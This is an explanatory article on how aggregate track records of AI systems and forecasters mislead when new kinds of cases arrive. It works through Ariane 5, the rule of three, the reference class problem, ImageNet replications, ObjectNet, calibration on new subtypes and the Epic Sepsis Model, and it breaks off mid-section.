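# When a strong track record misleads: trust in AI systems and forecasters on new kinds of cases

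## What a track record measures and when it carries over

A track record is a person's or system's past results, usually summarized in one figure, such as the share of answers that were right. People use it to decide how far to trust a forecaster, a surgeon or a piece of software with the next case. With AI systems, they often have little else to go on, because the systems' inner workings are hard to inspect. Past results are a sound guide to the next case as long as it resembles the cases in the record. If it does not, even an accurate figure can mislead.

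On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time, with guidance software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. About 37 seconds in, a number that depended on that speed became too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The guidance units shut down, and the rocket veered off course and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The same conversion had worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket's flight path never produced so large a number.

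### An average over types of case

Aggregate accuracy, the share of all past cases that a system handled correctly, is a weighted average. Sort the cases into types, meaning groups that share features which affect how likely failure is. Then

aggregate accuracy = sum over all types of (share of the type × accuracy on the type)

The accuracies describe the system. The shares describe the work that happened to come its way, and the single figure blends the two.

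Suppose a system gets 99% of routine cases right and 45% of unusual ones, and routine cases make up 98% of its record. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 45% = 97.9%. If the share of unusual cases then rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 45% = 77.4%, although the system hasn't changed. Counting errors by type would have revealed the weakness before the shift. In 10,000 cases from the old mix, the system makes 98 mistakes on the 9,800 routine cases and 110 on the 200 unusual ones, so unusual cases account for more than half of its errors.

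An aggregate figure can also rank two systems in the wrong order when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a rival system is 97% accurate on every kind of case. On the old mix, it is less accurate than the original system, which scores 97.9%. The rival becomes more accurate once unusual cases exceed about 3.7% of the work, and at 40% it leads by almost twenty percentage points. Nobody could predict this reversal from the two overall figures alone.

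Splitting the record into types of cases helps only if the types are the right ones, since a category like "unusual" still averages over many different cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method that searches for subgroups where performance has dropped sharply even though the overall change looks mild. A human expert still has to decide in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth finding.

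### When the work changes

Statisticians use the term distribution shift for any difference between the cases in the record and the new ones. How well the record predicts performance on the new cases depends on the kind of difference.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as in the worked example above. If the cases within each type have also stayed much the same, anyone who knows the accuracy on each type can calculate the new overall accuracy by putting the new shares into the formula.

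In a concept shift, the cases look the same as before, but the right answers to them have changed. Using new shares does not help, because the accuracies themselves have changed. An unseen type is one with no or almost no examples in the record, so there is no accuracy to put into the formula.

Real changes mix all of these. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out a way to pull them apart. They compare the old and new inputs and construct a "shared" set that gives most weight to inputs common in both. Write err(inputs, relation) for the average error on a set of inputs under the old or the new relation between input and answer. The total rise in error, err(new, new) − err(old, old), is then the sum of three differences:

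- err(shared, old) − err(old, old), the cost of meeting more of the hard cases that the record already contained;
- err(shared, new) − err(shared, old), the cost of a changed relation, on inputs that both settings have in common;
- err(new, new) − err(shared, new), the cost of inputs that were rare or absent in the old data.

The researchers tested their method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with identical entries had different chances of being employed in the two states. The method correctly attributed much of the drop in accuracy to this change in the relation between the census entries and employment. Adding education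 to the training data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

In another test they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under, who are easier to predict because most are still in school. It scored 66% on the general population, and the method attributed the drop mainly to inputs that were rare in the training data. Training on more people of all ages raised the score to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, the model scored 69%, and giving the older people more weight raised that to 80%. So similar-looking shortfalls called for adding a missing variable in one case, collecting more data in another and reweighting the existing data in the last.

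The calculation requires correct answers from the new setting, which usually means the system has already been used there. This limits its use for anyone who has to decide beforehand whether to trust the system. Cai and colleagues also concede that the line between "hard but familiar" and "new" is somewhat arbitrary.

The kind of data gives a rough idea of which kind of shift to expect. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes covariate shift as the common problem with images, since people label a picture much the same way wherever it comes from. In tables of records about people, the relation between the inputs and the outcome often changes, because the table omits a variable that matters. If the paper is right, systems that score patients or loan applicants from a database are more exposed to changes that reweighting can't repair.

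Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that when unseen types of input fall outside the region the old inputs covered, any expected answer fits the old data equally well. More data from the old region would not narrow it down. They instead match new inputs with nearby old ones and compare the right answers across each pair. The error limit they derive from this assumes that the system's output changes gradually as the input changes. That may be reasonable for many models, but it was false of the Ariane software, because a signed 16-bit number can only go up to 32,767 and the next value up was enough to halt the processor.

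### What a faultless record leaves open

The strength of the evidence from a record with no failures depends on the number of trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for larger n. A failure rate higher than that would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So at 95% confidence, zero failures in n trials rules out only failure rates above about 3/n.

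Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons who were reporting spotless results with keyhole surgery. They applied it to well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper limit for such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The exact formula is better for small n, but Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, note that the short rule agrees with it to the nearest percentage point once n is above 30.

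The rule gives a much weaker limit for rare types of case than for the record as a whole. Ten thousand faultless trials put the overall failure rate below about 0.03%. But a type that turns up once in 1,000 cases appears only about ten times in that record, so its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes roughly 300 faultless examples of the type, or some 300,000 cases in all. A type that turns up once in 10,000 cases has a better than one-in-three chance of not appearing in the record at all.

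Even these limits flatter the record if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two quantities: x, the long-run failure rate, and λ, the probability that one failure follows directly on another. The chance of n clean trials is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

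When λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 independent trials, a clean record has a probability of about 5%, matching the rule of three. With λ at 90%, the probability is about 73%. A system that fails one time in a hundred, but in long runs, will therefore usually pass such a test without a failure. Salako and Zhao give a reason to expect runs: inputs arrive in sequences, and a sequence can enter the region where the software fails and stay there for a while.

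In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object that the rule of three is too pessimistic and warn against treating an upper limit as an estimate. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of serious reactions. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and someone who starts from that figure, with a fair amount of uncertainty around it, gets an estimate of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

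They add that a pessimistic input need not lead to a cautious decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the pessimistic rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, lower than the 5.3% from the best estimate of that rate.

This argument is good but incomplete, because it doesn't supply the starting figure. For the contrast agent, that figure came from the old agent, because the two were judged to belong together. The people who built Ariane 5 made a similar judgement that it belonged with Ariane 4.

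### Which class a case belongs to

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, the success rate differs from class to class, and the record does not determine which one to use. A single robotaxi trip may be at night, in rain and on a road the company has driven for years. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main accounts of probability each run into a version of the problem, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. Treating the probability as a mere degree of belief does not remove the problem, since one still has to say which objective considerations ought to constrain the belief (*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, 2023).

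Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Among the 10 former Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and among the 3 Canadians, 2 did. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the counts imply that Alfred paid, because nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would otherwise make eleven payers instead of ten. The puzzle needs only the percentages.) Using the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because that class contains only Alfred.

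One reply is that some classes are more relevant than others, because we often know something about what causes the outcome. *The propensity theory* (2007) takes this view and offers a solution based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. The solution gives the intuitively right result for Ariane. Horizontal speed was what mattered to the code that failed, so the relevant class was flights with a similar speed profile, and the software had no record in that class.

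Causal knowledge can be wrong. The engineers' analysis found seven variables that might overflow, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one whose overflow destroyed the rocket, on the theory that their values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this theory against trajectory data. Roth and Tolbert argue more generally that a theory of the mechanism still needs testing on data.

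Roth and Tolbert's own reply relies on data, and it works for predictions in bulk. Suppose two models both match the observed frequencies in every class checked so far, yet often disagree about individuals. Roth and Tolbert collect the cases where the models disagree by more than some margin and split them by which model gives the higher probability. In the larger group, the models' average predictions differ by more than the margin, so at least one must miss the true frequency by more than half the margin. They correct that model on that group and repeat. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, and since the score cannot drop below zero, the process must end. By then the models agree on almost all cases. For a margin of five percentage points, Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes about 800 rounds and under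 34,000 data points.

That answers the worry that the choice of class is entirely arbitrary, but, as they acknowledge, it does not settle the single case. It also draws all its data from the same population as the future cases, so it cannot help with a type of case that the population has not yet produced.

Old evidence can keep part of its value when conditions change, though in practice people tend to treat it as either fully valid or worthless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much it keeps in an example where a self-driving car has a clean record from autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. Under the most pessimistic starting beliefs compatible with the assessor's judgements, 1,000 failure-free winter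 scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. Adding those 1,000 to 200 clean summer scenarios raises confidence in the safety target from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Beyond that the gain levels off, because the assessor's judgements about the two seasons limit how much the winter record can add. The ratio is about eight to one even though the assessor thinks the new conditions are easier, but the inputs are invented, so it should not be treated as a general figure.

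### Five questions to ask of a record

1. Does the new case come from the same source as the old ones? Part of the answer is available before any outcomes come in. Cai and colleagues train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones by their features alone, and where it can do so with confidence, the old results are a weak guide. The check cannot detect a changed relation between input and answer. Changes to the system matter as well: Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count software updates and retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt.

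2. Do types differ much in accuracy? If they do not, a change of mix is harmless. In the worked example the gap between types is 54 points, so every ten-point rise in the share of unusual cases costs 5.4 points of accuracy. With a gap of two points it would cost 0.2.

3. Are failures independent? Ariane 5 carried two guidance units so that one could take over from the other. Both ran the same software, and the backup failed a fraction of a second before the active unit, for the same reason. The design guarded against random hardware faults, where a second unit does help. A thousand copies of one AI model are in the position of those two units whenever they meet the same difficult input.

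4. Did anyone select or measure the record in a flattering way? This need not involve bad faith. A survey team that works near a college campus will collect easy cases without noticing. Ariane 5's guidance system went through a large number of simulated flights on the ground, but in those simulations other software stood in for the actual guidance units, so no number of successful runs could have exposed the fault. The Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

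5. Does failure cost the same in every type? Accuracy counts each error as one. If an error on an unusual case does fifty times the damage of a routine one, the system with the 97.9% record owes about 98% of the harm it causes to 2% of its cases.

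## Image classifiers on new photographs

An image classifier is a program that picks a label for a photograph, such as "goldfish" or "throne", from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled photographs and then test it on others they held back. This produces a good track record, with thousands of cases, known right answers and little sampling error. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is at most about one percentage point.

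That precision holds only for photographs collected in the same way as the test photographs. Test images usually come from the same source and period as the training images and are labelled by the same rules. For most of the 2010s, the standard collection was ImageNet, a set of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Classifiers' scores on its test images rose year after year and, by some measures, passed human accuracy.

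### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure. They went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took pictures uploaded in about the same period, and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that matched each category. At least ten workers looked at each image. The share who picked it is its "selection frequency", a rough measure of how obvious the label is. The researchers also mixed original ImageNet images into the task, then chose ten new images per category so that the new set had a similar distribution of selection frequencies to the original.

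Every model did worse on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the best model's loss was equal to about five years of progress in the field.

Overfitting to the old test does not appear to explain the drop in accuracy, although researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years. If that tuning had raised scores without any real improvement, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs. They lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

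Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they showed that small changes in how images are selected can have a large effect on accuracy. They built two more tests from the same pool of candidates, using images with higher selection frequencies. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test for one and 2.1 points higher for the other. All three new tests contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers had recognized, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

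Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the extra difficulty to noise in the ratings of how clear each image was, which came from only ten workers per image. ImageNet's makers had already removed unclear images, but the new Flickr pool contained many, so a highly rated Flickr image was more likely to be an unclear one that workers had overrated by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles look the same until you flip them again. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency (the share of workers who said an image matched its label) was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction, about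 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

This is a fair defence of the classifiers, which had mostly not got worse at images of equal clarity, but it does not justify relying on their scores. The mix of cases had moved towards a harder type, as in the weighted average in the previous section. A careful team trying to copy the old mix changed it by accident, could not see the change in its own data, and lowered the scores by about eight points. Someone who runs a classifier on whatever photographs come in has far less control over the mix.

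### Odd angles and odd backgrounds

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied how objects appeared in photographs. In pictures that people upload to share, a chair usually stands upright in a room where chairs belong. The team instead paid 5,982 crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, following phone instructions that randomly set the room, one of 50 rotations of the object and one of three camera angles. The team kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. In other ways the pictures were easy, since the object was near the centre and rarely hidden.

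Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet, across the 113 categories the two sets share. One widely used network, ResNet-152, got 29% right. It recognized plungers, safety pins and drills 60 to 80% of the time, but French presses, pitchers and plates less than 5% of the time. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Counting only the favourable settings recovered most of the lost accuracy. Seven people scored about 95% on the photographs, but that figure is preliminary and comes from a slightly different task, naming the objects in a scene.

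Clutter in the pictures caused part of the gap. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), cropped the pictures to the object, which recovered 20 to 30 points but left a gap of at least 15. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports the same remaining gap. Retraining on a few new examples did not fix the problem either. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per category, and accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 pictures per category, it reached only 50%.

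### Accuracy on the line

Better ImageNet models also did better on ObjectNet, as they had on ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is on more than 3,000 trained models. They scored each model on a test that resembled its training data and on one from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. On a suitably stretched scale, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Across 219 models, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. For satellite photographs from later years, the figure was 98.4%, even though the researchers scored each model on its worst region of the world. Older methods often lay on the same line as neural networks, and more training data moved a model along the line.

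Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty, and that difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose too that each classifier has a single skill level s, and labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Averaged over the whole test,

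accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test has a higher μ. If the spread σ stays the same, every classifier drops by the same amount on the stretched scale of the plots, which applies the inverse of Φ to each accuracy. The measured accuracies come close to this pattern. The shift that takes the best model from 82.9% to 72.2% would take AlexNet from 56.5% to about 42%, and AlexNet scored 44%.

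So classifiers can keep their ranking on new images even when their accuracy changes. As long as the line holds, the classifier with the better record will usually be the better choice. But the old scores can't show whether it is good enough for the job, because they contain no information about the μ of the new images. Locating the line requires labelled images from the new setting.

Accuracy on new photographs can sometimes be estimated without labels. Where models' accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other do too, and measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this breaks down when the training data contain a misleading cue. Agreement is then higher than accuracy, so an estimate based on it would be too high.

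### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In the most extreme one, models had to label slides of breast cancer tissue as containing tumour or not. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides. Models that scored 95% on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital, so the first score did not help in choosing between them.

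Their theory may partly explain this. It predicts a line when the change in the images is unrelated to the features the models have learned, and so hurts them all in much the same way. A change that removes a cue only some models use doesn't meet that condition.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models with higher accuracy on the old test did worse on the new one. In such cases, picking the top scorer on the old test means missing the best model for the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes how to produce the effect in the laboratory. Researchers colour handwritten digits so that the colour hints at the answer, mislabel some of the training images, and train models until they fit even the wrong labels. On new digits with a weaker link between colour and answer,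 models that were more accurate on the original kind of digits then tend to be less accurate. With clean labels, or if training stops early, they tend to be more accurate, as usual.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals within benchmarks where models with better scores on old images also seemed to score better on new ones. They trained up to 4,200 models per benchmark and used an optimizer to search the new images for subsets on which a better old score went with a worse new one. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

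An optimizer that searches for subsets with a reversed correlation will tend to find some, so the team checked each subset on models that had not been used to choose it, and the reversal held. Difficulty did not explain the reversal, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The subsets varied a lot in size, and in a benchmark of drawings the clear reversal covered only about 6% of the images. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the line is "often" an artifact of averaging, but they softened this to "can be" in the published paper.

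*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests that most popular benchmarks do not include the kind of change that would expose a misleading cue. If so, the line partly reflects which tests people have built, and a buyer should be slow to assume that it extends to a new workplace.

### Two ways to earn the same score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the classic example: a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may take any animal on grass for a cow.

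A medical example shows why an ordinary test cannot catch this. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs learned to rely heavily on the ink. The ink was excellent evidence in those photographs because it reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have rested on things the photographs don't show. The most accurate possible model for those photographs would therefore use the ink. But when the network is helping to make the diagnosis, there is no reason to expect ink on the skin.

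D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retell that case and distinguish it from a second problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Which model it produces then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and patient records. In every application they tried, held-out scores stayed the same but results on specially designed "stress tests" diverged. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a small example in which two accurate classifiers for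 spotting glasses had equal scores but relied on quite different irrelevant cues.

The two problems need different fixes. Retraining on the inked photographs would reproduce the fault, so fixing it requires changing the data. With underspecification, a sound model may already exist among those that score equally well on the standard test, and the task is to find it, possibly without losing any ordinary accuracy.

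Finding out whether a classifier relies on a misleading cue requires knowing which groups of images to test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that on a dataset called Follicles, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably across groups in the final test. When the researchers knew which images carried the misleading cue, choosing the model with the best validation score worked. When they had to rely on an automated method to label the groups, choosing by score was about as good as choosing at random.

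### Whether confidence gives warning

A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and the highest probability is its confidence. An operator could let the classifier answer when its confidence is high and send the other images to a person, which is called selective prediction. This approach depends on confidence falling when accuracy falls. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

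Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu tested this on new varieties of familiar things in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (August 2026). They trained networks to name a broad category, such as "dog" or "fungus", from pictures of some of its subtypes, then showed them other subtypes of the same categories. In the test built from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the networks trained on 3,427 species from 25 biological orders and then had to identify the orders of another 3,427 species.

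Across five network designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets (ImageNet, an ImageNet offshoot called BREEDS, and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images) and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. These are the results for one common network, ResNet-50, in percent:

| Test | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, new subtypes | Confidence, familiar subtypes | Confidence, new subtypes |
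|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |

On the ImageNet test, someone who trusted the confidence scores would expect about 18 errors per 100 images of new subtypes, but the actual number was 39.

A rule that abstains at low confidence would miss many errors on new subtypes. A threshold that sends 5% of the familiar images to a person sends only 12 to 16% of the images of new subtypes on the ImageNet and BREEDS tests, and 6% on iNaturalist. On ImageNet, the network gets 39 of every 100 new images wrong. Even if 16 of those 100 went to a person and all 16 were errors, 23 errors would still get through.

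Raising the threshold would catch more wrong answers, but the confidences also became less reliable at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 15 to 18 percentage points, except on iNaturalist, where it fell by 5. So when the classifier answers the same share of images, more of its confident answers are wrong. Rescaling the confidences can't fix this because it doesn't change their order.

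Su and colleagues tried rescaling confidence on new subtypes with a correction tuned on familiar ones. On the ImageNet test, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on new subtypes from 21.7 points to 17.8, compared with a corrected gap of 1.4 on familiar subtypes. A correction tuned on the new subtypes closes most of the gap, but using it requires knowing which images are new. A separate novelty detector, which measured how far an image lay from the training categories in the network's internal representation, did slightly worse than chance. According to the researchers, this happens because a network trained only on broad categories represents all the subtypes of a category similarly, so a new subtype looks like the familiar ones.

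When Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded familiar images until accuracy had dropped as much as it did on new subtypes, confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the new subtypes. An operator who has seen confidence drop appropriately on foggy or blurred pictures could easily conclude that confidence will fall whenever accuracy does.

The number of subtypes in a category's training data, which is known in advance, helped to predict how poorly calibrated the network would be on new subtypes. The network had trained on 117 kinds of dog and stayed well calibrated on new ones, while it was most overconfident in categories with few subtypes. When the researchers kept the number of images fixed and raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four, the extra calibration error on new subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. The count doesn't reliably identify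 which category will fail, but an operator can ask a supplier for it.

### Vision-language models

The scores from 2019 come from networks trained on ImageNet alone, so they don't show how well current systems perform. Many current systems are vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures on the web and can classify images without being trained for that task. Broader training seems to help. In one of Su and colleagues' checks, starting from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet cut the extra calibration error on new subtypes from 19.2 points to 12.8, though they did not test vision-language models.

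Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested several vision-language models, including CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2, on deliberately difficult pictures, such as objects with misleading words written on them. CLIP models performed significantly worse on one set of these images, and versions of CLIP hardened against attack could be more vulnerable than ordinary versions to naturally difficult pictures. Such models can therefore still fail on unusual images, but because these test cases were picked for their difficulty, the results don't provide an estimate of everyday accuracy.

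Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the subsets where the correlation between accuracy on old and new images had been negative. For these models it was positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models had no specific training on either set of images, so both may have been equally new to them. Alternatively, both may have been in the training data, since many of the datasets are public. ObjectNet's makers worried about such leaks in 2019 and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that anyone could check whether a copy had ended up in a training set.

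## A sepsis warning system in new hospitals

Doctors often disagree about which patients have sepsis and when it began, so anyone who tests a program for predicting sepsis has to choose a definition and decide which of the program's predictions to count. Both choices mattered a great deal for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted while the main evidence for it was its developer's own figures.

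Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 4% rise in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. The early signs of sepsis are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses, so a program that recognized it before the staff did could save lives.

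Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018. More than half of US hospitals used the company's record-keeping software in 2021. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Several times an hour, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's electronic record. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that their hospital sets. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms.

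Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83:

AUC = probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it

A coin flip would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model an AUC of 1. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is not a share of patients, though Tech Brew (2021) described Epic's figure as flagging sepsis accurately 76% of the time. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, a hospital can't use it to work out how many of its alerts will be false.

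### The test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Using criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They then looked at the scores the model had given those patients before they met the criteria.

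The model's AUC was 0.63. Michigan set the alert threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would have been 109, Healthcare Innovation reported.

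Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

Some of the false alarms follow from the rarity of sepsis:

share of alerts that are right = (share of cases caught × sepsis rate) / (share of cases caught × sepsis rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − sepsis rate))

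The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis. Since 6.6% of patients had sepsis, 12% of its alerts were correct, which matches the researchers' figure. Even if the model had caught every case at the same false-alarm rate, only about 30% of its alerts would have been correct.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Epic added that a threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) mentions a tool that lets customers measure the model's accuracy on their own patients. The point about the threshold is a fair response to the false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases. It also could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across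 all thresholds. If the model needed local tuning, Epic's published range was weak evidence of how well the model would work in any hospital that had not tuned it.

### Different patients and a different definition

Part of the gap came from differences in the patients. A follow-up study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that in sicker patients, sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems.

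Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, list the nine results. The AUC ranged from 0.54, at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis, to 0.72, at two hospitals where 4 to 5% did. Adding two Michigan studies gave eleven results with a pooled AUC of 0.65, and all eleven were below Epic's range.

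The definition of sepsis had changed as well. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to these definitions rather than to Epic's calculations, saying that hospitals bill in different ways and that clinicians miss some cases. Under Michigan's criteria, the correct label for the same patient could be different, which makes this a concept shift. Dutta and colleagues mention another study of the same model that identified sepsis by diagnostic codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

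### Inputs that contain the doctors' suspicions

The model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because someone had already noticed the danger.

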